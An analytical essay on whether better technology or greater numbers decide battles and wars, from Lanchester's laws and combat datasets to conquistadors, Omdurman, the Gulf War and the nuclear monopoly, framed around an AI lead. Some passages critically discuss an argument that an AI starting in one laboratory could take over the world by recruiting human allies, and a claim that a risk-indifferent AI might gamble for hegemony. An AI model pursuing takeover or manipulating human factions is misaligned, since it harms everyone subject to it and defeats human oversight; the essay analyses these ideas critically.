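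Christopher Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute, is harsher in its *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016). He lists nine tests on land battles since 1975, all using data collected by the institute or its predecessor, and none of them established the square law. He adds that no test on real data has shown that Lanchester's equations apply to ground combat, which seems too strong given Iwo Jima. But air battles are the fairer test, because Lanchester had aircraft in mind, as does RAND.

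### The exponent in the air

In 1940 the German air force attacked Britain by day for months, and both sides recorded their sorties (one sortie is one flight by one aircraft) and aircraft losses. *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) fitted the general equations to the daily figures from 14 August to 30 October. British losses rose as the number of German sorties to the power 1.2, and German losses rose as the same number to the power 0.9. The number of British sorties does not appear in either formula.

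On these figures, if the Luftwaffe doubled its effort, British losses rose by a factor of about 2.3 and German losses by a factor of about 1.9. Large raids thus slightly favoured the Germans, and Johnson and MacKay confirm that days with many sorties were on average better for the Luftwaffe. Under the same formulas, doubling the British effort would not have changed either side's losses. The ratio of losses did not depend significantly on the ratio of forces, although under the square law it should have.

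Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's journal *Air Power Review*, found that combat in several air campaigns consistently failed to follow the square law. The effect of extra aircraft depends on whether the attacker or the defender sends them. According to *How far can mathematical models of war and combat be trusted*, a summary of MacKay's work for the REF, a British assessment of university research, the evidence comes from the Battle of Britain, other air campaigns of the Second World War, the war between the United States and Japan, and Korea.

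In 1940, British commanders disagreed about whether to assemble several squadrons into a "Big Wing" before engaging or to send squadrons up as soon as they were ready. The square law favours the Big Wing. If a defender's numbers matter as little as the Battle of Britain figures suggest, the time spent assembling it was probably wasted.

This evidence counts against RAND's calculation. With Hartley's exponent of 0.70, the 300 excellent fighters win and keep about 199 aircraft, slightly more than under the linear law. Other published calculations have the same problem. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* discusses an earlier RAND analysis in which Chinese aircraft face a 27-to-1 disadvantage in quality and numbers still make a dramatic difference. To break even, China would need a little over five times as many aircraft under the square law, but 27 times as many under the linear law.

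These results come from pilots armed with guns, who had to find one another by eye and often failed. A swarm whose software assigns targets might follow the square law more closely, but none of the air campaigns in these studies shows that pattern.

### What the odds tell an attacker

Daily losses are hard to explain, but it is easier to record who won. The Dupuy Institute's *The World War I Cases from the Division-level Database* is part of a series that compares numerical odds with results. The main dataset has 672 engagements from 1904 to 1991, mostly between forces of about a division (typically 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers). The last column of the table leaves out 102 engagements in which the attacker only probed the enemy's position or made a limited attack.

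| Attackers per defender | Engagements | Attacker won | Attacker won, without limited attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.49 | 9 | 22% | 25% |
| 0.50–0.99 | 77 | 42% | 52% |
| 1.00–1.49 | 150 | 55% | 62% |
| 1.50–1.99 | 123 | 59% | 66% |
| 2.00–2.49 | 56 | 71% | 80% |
| 2.50–2.99 | 53 | 83% | 83% |
| 3.00–3.49 | 48 | 69% | 70% |
| 3.50–3.98 | 30 | 77% | 76% |
| 4.06–5.87 | 66 | 65% | 73% |
| 6.06–7.90 | 17 | 88% | 88% |
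| 8.20–17.87 | 22 | 100% | 100% |

Outnumbering the enemy clearly helps. Attackers who were outnumbered by less than two to one won 42% of the time, while those with between 2.5 and three times the defender's numbers won 83% of the time. A 2014 American army manual states that a defender has a better than even chance against an attacker three times as strong, but attackers with an advantage of between 2.5 and 3.5 to one won about three-quarters of the time.

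But the success rate then falls, to 65% at odds between four and six to one. Leaving out the limited attacks raises this to 73%, which is still lower than the rate at half those odds. Since more soldiers can hardly have made attacks less likely to succeed, commanders probably assembled four or five times the enemy's numbers mainly where they expected the position to be very hard to take. The table therefore shows how often attacks succeeded at the odds commanders chose, which may be a poor guide to how much adding troops would help a particular attack.

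The difficulty is worse in the institute's collection of 243 battles between 1600 and 1900. Outnumbered attackers won 54% of the time, and attackers with 1.5 to three times the defender's numbers won 59%. Lawrence attributes the small difference partly to the selection of battles and partly to outnumbered attackers who attacked because they had better training, morale or position.

Among these battles, the 49 from the American Civil War come closest to an experiment that holds quality constant. Officers on both sides had mostly trained at the same academy, and their soldiers fought in the same way with the same muskets and artillery. Outnumbered attackers won only two of 14 battles, those with up to twice the defender's numbers won eight of 26, and those with more than twice won six of nine. Numbers make a visible difference when neither side is better, although defenders had a large advantage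 in that war and the groups are small.

Kirkpatrick (2021), in *How Important are Superior Numbers*, studied losses in the same war. Earlier work had found no clear relationship between the sizes of two armies and their losses. Kirkpatrick found one by counting only the troops who were effectively engaged. If one side had twice as many troops in action, it took half as many losses as the other. Kirkpatrick presents this as a limitation of the square law, which it is when the law is applied to whole armies. But the square law predicts this inverse relationship for units that are actually shooting at each other. The law may therefore be right about the fighting but wrong, or at least easy to misuse, about how much of an army takes part. The larger power's surplus would then be worth a great deal if it could be brought into action and very little otherwise. However, the finding depends on how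 reliably a historian can work out, 150 years later, which regiments were effectively engaged.

### German and Soviet divisions in 1943

The institute's data also give a rough measure of quality, because in some battles the same two armies took turns attacking. The next table covers 73 engagements around Kharkov and Kursk.

| Attacker | Attackers per defender | Engagements | Attacks that succeeded |
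|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.63–1.06 | 5 | 80% |
| German | 1.18–1.87 | 17 | 94% |
| German | 1.91 and above | 21 | 100% |
| Soviet | 0.40–1.05 | 10 | 30% |
| Soviet | 1.20–1.65 | 11 | about 50% |
| Soviet | 1.91–2.89 | 9 | 56% |

German attackers with roughly equal numbers succeeded more often than Soviet attackers with two or three times the defender's numbers. Lawrence concludes that, unit for unit, the Germans were two or three times better.

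A crude calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that German quality multiplied the effective size of a German force by b, and that success depended only on the resulting effective odds. These were 0.85 × b for a German attack at odds of about 0.85 to 1, and 2.4 / b for a Soviet attack at about 2.4 to 1. The German attacks succeeded more often, so 0.85 × b must be larger than 2.4 / b, which makes b at least 1.7. This lower limit is rough because there were only five engagements in one group and nine in the other.

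American and British divisions did much better than the Soviets when they attacked the Germans in 1944. At odds between about 2 and 2.5 to one, 90% of their attacks succeeded, and at 2.7 to one or more, all 42 succeeded. Lawrence describes the Western Allies and the Germans as roughly equal in competence. The German army's advantage was therefore specific to one enemy and one period, and training, experience and command may have mattered more than weapons.

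Even so, the German offensive at Kursk failed, and less than two years later the Soviet army took Berlin. An army that is twice as good can win most of its engagements and still lose the war if the enemy can replace its losses and attack again elsewhere. The engagement data cover each battle separately, so they leave out this advantage of the larger power.

Numerical odds alone are a poor guide to who will win. In *Predicting Battle Outcomes with Classification Trees*, Coban (2001) trained models on battles from 1600 to 1982 to predict the winner through a series of yes-or-no questions. Countable quantities, such as the ratios of soldiers, guns and tanks, could not explain the results by themselves. With ratings of leadership, training, morale, technology and other factors, the best models correctly predicted up to 79% of the battles they had not been trained on. Leadership was the most useful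 rating for several hundred years, but air sorties, tanks and intelligence became more important in the twentieth century.

Historians usually know who won when they rate a general, though, and winning tends to make a general look good. The estimate that German divisions were two or three times better has a related weakness: it is derived from the results of the battles, so it can't also explain them. Testing it would require using it to predict the results of different battles.

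### Fleets

At sea the case for numbers looks much stronger. Tangredi (2023), in *Bigger Fleets Win*, examined 28 naval wars, or wars in which naval combat contributed substantially to the result, over about 1,200 years. Tangredi, a retired American naval captain, credits the larger fleet with 25 of them, though elsewhere in the article some of these appear to be wars between roughly equal fleets that better strategy or training decided. Only three went to a smaller fleet with better technology:

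- the Byzantine Empire, which had an incendiary weapon called Greek fire, against a series of enemies until about the year 1000
- Portugal against the Mamluks, the Ottomans and their allies in the Indian Ocean between 1500 and 1580
- the British East India Company and several European states against China between about 1840 and 1900

Tangredi's explanation is that technological advantages at sea do not last. Japan entered the Second World War with the Zero fighter and better torpedoes than the Americans had. The United States soon found countermeasures or built its own versions, while building far more ships than Japan. Each country started with eight aircraft carriers. During the war Japan built the equivalent of 18 more and the United States built 144, counting small escort carriers and, depending on the counting method, some ships for the Royal Navy. No plausible advantage in quality could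 have made up for eight times as many new carriers, except perhaps if Japan had won before most of the American ones were finished.

In the Napoleonic wars, the larger fleet won although it didn't have the better ships. Tangredi cites a naval officer of the time who thought French shipbuilding was a century ahead of Britain's. Britain's crews were better trained, but Tangredi credits the number of British ships with keeping Napoleon from crossing the Channel.

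The total of 25 out of 28 is still weaker evidence than it seems. Tangredi does not report how often a smaller fleet had the better technology in the first place. Three victories would be a poor record if this happened in 25 wars, but quite a good one if it happened in five. Technology also counts as superior only if it determined the result of at least one major engagement, so a small fleet whose excellent ships never won one would not count as technologically superior. The claim is also restricted to fleets of equal professional competence, and Tangredi notes that a state that can afford a large fleet can usually afford to train it.

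In each of the three exceptions, the other side couldn't copy or counter the weapon for a long time. The first of these periods ended, by Tangredi's account, once the Arabs learned to use an equivalent of Greek fire. This is consistent with the rule that better technology beats a larger fleet if the war ends before the enemy catches up, though the study's twenty-eight wars are too few to establish it.

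### Whole wars

Because a war involves more than its battles, researchers who study whole wars usually compare countries, not armies. According to The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined 196 wars over two centuries and found that the side with greater military strength and population won 71% of them. That is better than the 50% expected by chance, but the side that was stronger by these measures still failed to win more than 50 of the wars.

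Most researchers measure strength with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's shares of the world's total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. It therefore measures quantity almost entirely. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested how well the ratio of two countries' capabilities predicts the outcome of militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. They found that the ratio was "barely better than random guessing".

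The failure was partly due to how the components were combined. Carroll and Kenkel gave the same data to machine-learning methods, which could combine the components in more complicated ways, and the resulting score improved on guessing by ten times as much. That gain can still be modest, because the original improvement was tiny. Such a score also gives little idea of why one side wins, since nobody chose its formula for a reason that can be stated simply.

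*The power of nations* (Beckley, 2018) proposes measuring a country's power by multiplying its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, by its GDP per head. GDP alone overstates the power of large, poor countries because they spend much of it on feeding, policing and protecting their own people. Beckley's measure is meant to approximate what is left after these costs. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of Beckley's later book, explains that GDP per head stands in for how efficiently a country turns resources into military strength.

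Beckley's measure multiplies GDP by income per head. Since GDP is population times income per head, the measure equals population times the *square* of income per head. If income is a rough sign of quality, this reverses Lanchester's square law, which squares numbers and not quality. By Beckley's measure, a country that is twice as rich per head as its rival is equal to it when the rival has four times as many people.

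Beckley tested the new measure on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. thirdwave's *The Power of Nations Code* (2021), an attempt to reproduce the test, describes the method. For each war, one side's score is divided by the two sides' total, and a regression estimates how well that share predicts whether the country that started the war won. Beckley found that the measure predicted outcomes more accurately than GDP or CINC.

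Beckley's example is the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century. China's GDP and military budget were more than twice Britain's, and it had 800,000 soldiers to the 7,000 Britain sent, but Britain won. Under the square law, Britain could have won a single battle against all 800,000 only if each British soldier had been as effective as more than 13,000 Chinese soldiers. Most of the 800,000 were never in the same place as the British, because China was too poor and had too many other troubles to bring them there.

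Britain also had better ships and guns, which complicates the interpretation. Rich countries tend to have more advanced weapons, better-educated soldiers, better roads and more money to spare, and income per head reflects all of these. In earlier work, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly (2010), Beckley found that democracy and Western culture do not explain differences in military power between countries with the same income per head. Nobody has separated technology from the other benefits of wealth in the same way. Beckley's result therefore supports the advanced power only if its lead in AI is part of a generally richer and more efficient economy. Under his formula, one excellent laboratory would add little to a poor country's score.

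A related measure, the *surplus domestic product* of Anders, Fariss and Markowitz, deducts costs directly. Williams describes it in *The Balance of Power and War* as GDP minus the cost of keeping the population at bare subsistence. It would treat two equally large surpluses as equal, whatever the countries' technology.

Neither approach accounts for distance or the will to fight. *The Deficiency of Disparity* (Steinback and Childs, 2023) examines three wars in which the weaker power won or forced a stalemate: Japan's war with Russia in 1904–05, the recent war in Afghanistan, and Ukraine's war with Russia. It emphasises power projection, the ability to use military force far from home. Russia had far more soldiers than Japan in 1904, but most were at the other end of a continent. A power with three times as many factories as a more technologically advanced rival might have the same trouble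 if the fighting took place on the rival's side of an ocean.

According to the Dupuy Institute, the American military scholar Stephen Biddle thought that the usual ways of assessing military power were each plausible but that none had been empirically proven. These include Lanchester's equations, the three-to-one rule and Biddle's own preferred approach, which focuses on how armies use their forces.

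### Who chooses to fight

All these datasets include only fights that took place. Suppose that an attack succeeds whenever the ratio of attackers to defenders, multiplied by the quality of the attacking troops, is at least 1.5, and that commanders know this. A commander with ordinary troops waits until they outnumber the defenders three to two. A commander whose troops are twice as good attacks with three soldiers for every four defenders. Both win, so a statistician who has only the troop numbers finds that outnumbered attackers do as well as the rest, and might conclude that numbers don't matter, although either commander would have lost with a third fewer troops.

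Among states, the weaker side can also give way. Threefold superiority that is obvious to both governments may lead to concessions instead of war. Wars are more likely when both sides expect to win, which Beckley attributes to false optimism. That happens most easily when the balance is close or one side has overlooked the other's advantage. Records of wars therefore understate the value of an obvious advantage, whether in factories or technology. A secret lead in AI would be different, since a rival unaware of it would have no reason to back down.

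The records also include few battles between sides with a large technological gap. Of the 672 division-level engagements, 576 are from the Second World War, when the main armies had broadly similar weapons, and only 15 are from the Gulf War of 1991. The records lack recent combat between conventional forces with similarly advanced technology and competence, too. Tangredi quotes a 2017 complaint from the Dupuy Institute that the previous 25 years had no examples of it. A formula fitted to these data can give a rough value for divisions two or three times better than the enemy's, but not for weapons the enemy can't counter. There are too few such cases to average, so historians have to examine them one at a time.

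## Historical cases of large technological gaps

Technological gaps between rival powers have ranged from many centuries to a few years. The Spaniards who invaded Mexico in 1519 had steel, horses and gunpowder, while the Aztecs fought with wooden clubs edged with volcanic glass. The American-led coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 was perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead, and the United States had the atomic bomb only four years before the Soviet Union. Technology has not decided wars by itself, because wider gaps sometimes produced more complete victories, but armies with much better weapons also lost.

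### Centuries: the Iberian conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan. The city fell in August 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro marched into the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers, kidnapped the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him for months. Between 1506 and 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured a chain of ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand soldiers at a time.

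Kokotajlo, who tells these stories in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), thinks they undermine the common assumption that an AI starting out in one laboratory would need godlike technology to take over the world, because it would have to be stronger than everyone else combined. The conquistadors' technology was better than their enemies', but far from godlike. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo points out that their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Afonso's enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did.

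Kokotajlo gives technology only part of the credit for the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. The invaders also had more relevant experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such invaders. In the talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as largely persuading people to obey. A small force wins a fight, some of the losers join it, and the larger force wins the next fight, so it never has to beat everyone at once.

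The early fights were one-sided enough to start this process. Near Potonchán in 1519, according to HistoryNet, 630 Spaniards routed about 10,000 Maya. An army outnumbered 16 to one needs soldiers about 250 times as effective as the enemy's under the square law, but only 16 times as effective under the linear law. The lower figure is easier to believe of armoured men with horses and guns whose attackers could not all reach them at once.

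By the end, though, the Spaniards were a tiny part of the army fighting on their side. Some 6,000 indigenous warriors already accompanied a few hundred Spaniards on the first march to Tenochtitlan in November 1519, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. For the final siege, New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* gives about 1,000 to 1,400 Spaniards and 80,000 native allies, against 100,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Seen this way, the siege was a battle between two huge local armies, one of which included some foreign specialists.

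The usual story gives the allies a minor role because it comes mainly from Cortés and his soldiers. In Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the archaeologist David Carballo describes their accounts as Spanish men "aggrandizing their own story". *Myths of military revolution* argues more generally that the innovations that transformed warfare within Europe were absent from European expeditions overseas. It holds that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to states too strong to fight.

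Kokotajlo answers that an AI could also recruit allies, perhaps by advising one human faction against another. The Spaniards ended up ruling their allies, in breach of the treaties they had signed. His argument is a fair defence of the claim that a small force can take over a large region, but it applies less well to an advanced power at war with another state. Cortés could recruit city-states that resented Aztec rule, whereas a rival whose provinces are loyal would offer no such allies and would keep its factories.

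Disease is the other common objection. Smallpox devastated the Aztecs in the autumn of 1520, months before the siege, and killed their ruler Cuitláhuac, according to World History Encyclopedia. The defenders were still fighting off smallpox and starvation the following summer, according to an article from Oxford University Press. Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo replied to commenters that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and escaped from the city. He added that it struck Cortés's allies too, and that Afonso won without it. Even if an epidemic had killed nine Aztecs in ten, several hundred thousand would have faced a few hundred Spaniards. But a society that has lost so many people may have no working chain of command, so its strength could fall by much more than nine-tenths.

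Afonso, who had no help from disease, also achieved the least. Spain ruled Mexico and Peru for about three centuries, which is as close to lasting domination as any of these cases comes. Afonso won battles and a profitable string of harbours, but in 1513 he failed to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of a book by Jason Sharman, notes that between 1500 and 1800 Europeans secured mostly small coastal footholds in Africa and Asia. Europeans with somewhat better ships and cannon gained very little territory beyond the coast when their enemies had gunpowder and resistance to the same diseases.

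### Industrial armies in Africa

By the late nineteenth century European armies had breech-loading rifles, machine guns, steamships and railways. Three of their battles in Africa had very different results. The European-led forces in the table include many African soldiers, and most of the figures are rough estimates.

| Battle | European-led force | Opposing force | European-led dead | Opposing dead |
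|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isandlwana, 1879 | 1,800 (Britain) | 20,000 (Zulu kingdom) | 1,300 | at least 1,000 |
| Adwa, 1896 | 17,000 (Italy) | up to 100,000 (Ethiopia) | 6,000 | at least 4,000 |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 25,000 (Britain and Egypt) | 50,000 (Mahdist state, Sudan) | about 50 | at least 10,000 |

At Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum, General Herbert Kitchener's troops stood with their backs to the river, and gunboats supported them with fire. The Mahdists, whose religious movement had ruled Sudan since 1885, charged across open ground in daylight. They came under fire from artillery more than two kilometres away, then from machine guns and rifles, and very few got near the British line.

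About 200 Mahdists died for each of Kitchener's soldiers killed. Under the linear law, the Mahdists would have needed 200 times as many men as Kitchener to break even, or five million. Under the square law, the same losses imply that Kitchener's army had a quality advantage of about 400, because the Mahdists had twice as many soldiers. To break even, they would have needed 20 times as many men as Kitchener (the square root of 400), or half a million. Sudan could not have assembled an army of either size.

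The Mahdist commanders also made the slaughter easier. They decided against attacking at night, when the machine guns would have been far less useful. Later in the morning, two large Mahdist forces attacked a single brigade of Sudanese and Egyptian troops from different directions. They attacked one after the other, so the brigade had just enough time to turn and face each. If they had arrived together, they might have destroyed it.

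The British lost at Isandlwana despite having much better weapons. They had breech-loading rifles and two field guns, while the Zulus relied mainly on spears, with some old muskets. The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, had left his camp unfortified and had marched off that morning with about half his force to look for the Zulu army in the wrong place. The remaining soldiers held a line too long for their numbers, and the Zulus got around its ends. That evening, about 150 men with the same rifles barricaded a nearby mission station, Rorke's Drift, with sacks of maize and biscuit boxes, and held it against more than 3,000 Zulus. Seventeen of the defenders died.

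At Adwa the gap in weapons had almost closed. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying rifles and artillery abroad, some of them from Italy, and tens of thousands of his soldiers had modern guns. The Italian brigades advanced at night with poor maps and lost contact with one another, and the Ethiopians defeated them one at a time. Under the square law, a smaller force can beat a larger one by fighting its parts separately, but at Adwa the larger Ethiopian force used this method.

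The aftermath of each battle depended less on the battle itself than on the forces the European state could and would send next. Britain reinforced its army after Isandlwana, and in July 1879 about 5,000 troops with Gatling guns, fighting in a tight formation, broke the Zulu army at Ulundi and lost about a dozen men. Italy gave up after Adwa and recognised Ethiopia's independence within the year. After Omdurman, Britain controlled Sudan until 1956.

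Kitchener took more than two years to reach Omdurman and built a railway across the desert to supply his army. His army was outnumbered but had a far larger economy behind it, as the British also did against the Zulus. Omdurman is therefore good evidence that better weapons can defeat greater numbers in a battle, but it doesn't show whether they can win a war for the side with fewer factories.

### Decades: the Gulf War

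Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the advantage an American-led coalition had in 1991, when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and according to *Situational Awareness* it at least roughly matched the coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. Iraq had also had time to dig in, so the attackers would normally have needed three to five times as many soldiers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

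Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years: guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked in darkness and dust.

*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) gives a different account of the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole, though not in several of the hardest fights. Air attacks destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks there before the ground war started, or around 1,800 by Biddle's figures, so perhaps half or more of the 3,000 never met a coalition tank. Some 2,000 survived, and the crews of at least 600 fought back, which is more tanks than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Yet the attackers lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its lopsided victory of 1967.

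Better tanks alone cannot explain this. The US Marines attacked mainly in M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, older than Iraq's best, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its modern M1A1s. In hundreds of earlier mock battles at the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s had almost always lost to a highly skilled opposing force that simulated having Soviet T-72 tanks, like Iraq's.

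Biddle also thinks Iraqi incompetence alone can't explain the outcome, because other badly led armies had lost before without results like these. He argues that the new weapons and Iraqi mistakes magnified each other's effects, because the mistakes created openings for the weapons that a competent enemy would have denied.

His main example is the battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, an American cavalry troop of nine M1 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles ran into a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard. In about 40 minutes the troop hit 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The heaps were visible from thousands of metres away, and American shells went through them. The Iraqi outposts sent no warning, so many crews were out of their vehicles. After weeks of bombing, some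 took the first explosions for another air raid and ran for the shelters.

The American army and the Institute for Defense Analyses reconstructed the battle in a computer simulation and reran it with one or more conditions changed. The table gives the American losses out of 68 armoured vehicles.

| Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | American thermal sights | American air supremacy | American vehicles lost |
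|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | None | Yes | Yes | 2 (as in the real battle) |
| Poor | Received | Yes | Yes | about 2 |
| Good | None | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Good | Received | Yes | Yes | almost 50 |
| Poor | None | No | Yes | 16 |
| Poor | Received | No | Yes | 39 |
| Poor | None | No | No | 40 |

When the simulated Iraqis dug in properly and received a warning, they lost about 30 vehicles instead of 86. The loss-exchange ratio went from 43 to one in the Americans' favour to worse than one to one, although the Americans had the same equipment. A combat model with a fixed q would not show this change, because q depended on how the enemy behaved. American skill also mattered. In one run, the attackers arrived strung out instead of in formation and lost more than 25 vehicles even against the unprepared Iraqis.

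But some results in the table favor the advanced power. Correcting one of the two mistakes hardly helped the Iraqis, because the other was enough for the Americans to destroy them. They had to get nearly everything right, which few armies do. When the Iraqis were alert but badly dug in, taking away the Americans' thermal sights raised American losses from two vehicles to 39. Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but makes much less difference between equally skilled ones.

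Several analysts disagreed, and Biddle (1997) answers them in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. Daryl Press argued that either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough on its own. He cited Burqan, where Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, and Wadi Al Batin, where the M1's armour protected it even at close range. Biddle replied that Burqan involved no assault on prepared defences, which is normally where losses are heaviest. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored only four to 11 hits from point-blank range but still knocked out four M1s, so better gunners might have done far more damage.

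Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts complained that Biddle relied almost entirely on a simulation of one short battle, and they credited the coalition's better awareness of what was happening around it. Biddle pointed out that the simulation filled about eight of his article's 40 pages. But his strongest numbers come from it, and a simulation can only reproduce the effects of skill that its programmers put in.

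Biddle and Press are partly explaining different things. Press asks why the coalition won so easily, and Biddle asks why it won with less than a tenth of the usual losses. Biddle grants that the victory itself surprised nobody. Press's question is more useful for predicting which power would win, while Biddle's matters more for Aschenbrenner's further claim that the leader could crush a rival "without taking significant casualties".

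Skill can compensate for inferior technology only up to a point. Biddle suspects that Iraq would have done about as badly with American equipment, but he accepts that gross technological inferiority would have disabled any army. If a lead in AI were worth a century of weapons development, the war might look more like Omdurman than 73 Easting.

The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) infers from Biddle's work that human skill will become more important as AI and autonomous weapons spread. That may be wrong if AI supplies the skill. Software that chose good positions and reliably sent warnings would have prevented the Iraqis' worst mistakes, and it might not have needed to be the best available. If so, the larger power could protect itself against a modest technological gap with AI a year behind its rival's, though the rival's better model might find subtler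 mistakes to exploit.

The coalition won its battles and the limited war it had set out to fight. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

### A few years: the American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. No other technological lead of a few years has involved such a powerful weapon. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

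One reason is that the Americans had very few bombs. They had about nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 the year after that. Each of the early bombs weighed more than four tonnes, and several dozen people needed about two days to assemble one. In 1948 only around 30 American bombers could carry them, and the crews would have needed bases much closer to the Soviet Union than the United States is.

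In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of the country's war plan, which called for attacks on 70 Soviet cities with more than 130 atomic bombs. Assuming the bombers got through, the committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or the Soviet army to lose the ability to advance into western Europe. The Soviet Union had kept fighting in the war against Germany despite losing about 27 million people.

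The Soviet army was thus a counterweight to the bomb. The United States had cut its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million by 1947, while the Soviet Union still had nearly three million, many of them already in central Europe. Because of its size and position, the Soviet army could do great harm to America's allies if the United States attacked Soviet cities, though it could not protect the cities themselves.

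Political restraint mattered too. President Truman kept the bombs in a civilian agency's custody and reserved for himself the decision to use them. One participant in Katja Grace's reading group argued that a government would probably refuse a gamble with equal chances of world hegemony and destruction, while an AI indifferent to risk might accept it. But if the Harmon committee was right that the planned attack would not have won the war, restraint was not the only obstacle by 1949.

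The American nuclear stockpile passed a thousand bombs in 1953, but by then the Soviet Union had bombs of its own. The American monopoly ended before the United States could make the weapon in decisive quantities. An AI lead could have the same problem, because factories would still have to build the weapons that a better model designs, and a one-year lead leaves only a year to do so.

### Winning the battles in Vietnam

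American forces in Vietnam had helicopters, jet bombers and far more firepower than their opponents, and they lost hardly any large battles. About 58,000 Americans died in the war. The Vietnamese government later estimated that 1.1 million communist fighters died, though South Vietnamese troops did much of the fighting against them and lost some 200,000 or more. North Vietnam captured Saigon in April 1975, two years after the last American combat troops had left.

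For several years American commanders tried to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them. But about 200,000 North Vietnamese men reached military age every year, and the communist forces started most of the fights, so they could reduce their losses by fighting less. Many of their weapons came from Soviet and Chinese factories that the United States was not willing to bomb, so North Vietnam had more resources than its own small economy could provide.

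Owens (2006), in *Transformation*, repeats a story that the military writer Harry Summers liked to tell. In 1969, Pentagon analysts fed a computer all the figures they had on the United States and North Vietnam and asked when the Americans would win. The result was "You won in 1964." The story is weak evidence, but the analysts' difficulty was real. They could count bombs and battalions, but they had no comparable measure of how many deaths each side would accept.

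AI could change part of this, because American voters might have tolerated the war for longer if robots had done the fighting. Robots would have done less for the South Vietnamese government, which needed to survive after the United States withdrew.

### The conquests nobody remembers

Famous cases are a biased sample, because people remember the small expeditions that brought down empires and forget the ones that achieved nothing. Scholars of the Spanish conquest have focused on the Aztec and Inca empires, as Vergara and Quiroz (2024) observe in *Extending Conquest History*, a review of recent books about lesser-known ventures.

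Several of those ventures failed even though they had much the same technology as Cortés and Pizarro. Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought at Tenochtitlan, brought 700 men to the Andes in 1534 to take a share of Peru, and nearly all of them deserted to his Spanish rivals. The Welsers, a German banking house, tried to colonize Venezuela in 1529 and had failed by 1546. In Chile, the Mapuche still controlled their own territory in 1640. They lived in small self-contained communities whose peacetime chiefs had little authority, so an invader could not take control by capturing a single ruler.

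Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico in 1520, set out for Florida in 1527 with an expedition of 600. *He was shipwrecked in Texas in 1528* (Garrido Palacios, 2024) follows four survivors who spent nearly a decade among the indigenous peoples of North America. One of them, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, wrote a chronicle of it, but he has never belonged to the traditional canon of explorers, according to Not Even Past's *Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca*. Similarly, many more people have heard of the Anglo-Egyptian victory at Omdurman than of the defeat in 1883, when the Mahdists almost wiped out an Egyptian army of about 10,000 that had modern rifles, artillery and a British commander.

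Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking his cases. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and he found Afonso after 20 minutes of searching. This is some evidence for his denial because the prediction could have failed, but he was looking for another success. When an audience member at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that the Americas had no other empires to attack like the ones Cortés and Pizarro conquered.

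The failures are consistent with Kokotajlo's claim that a small force can *occasionally* conquer a much larger one, but they affect estimates of how often it happens. Three successes in six attempts would suggest that a moderate technological lead is very dangerous, while three in 30 would suggest that it is unlikely to bring victory. There is no agreed list of attempts from which to calculate the real rate.

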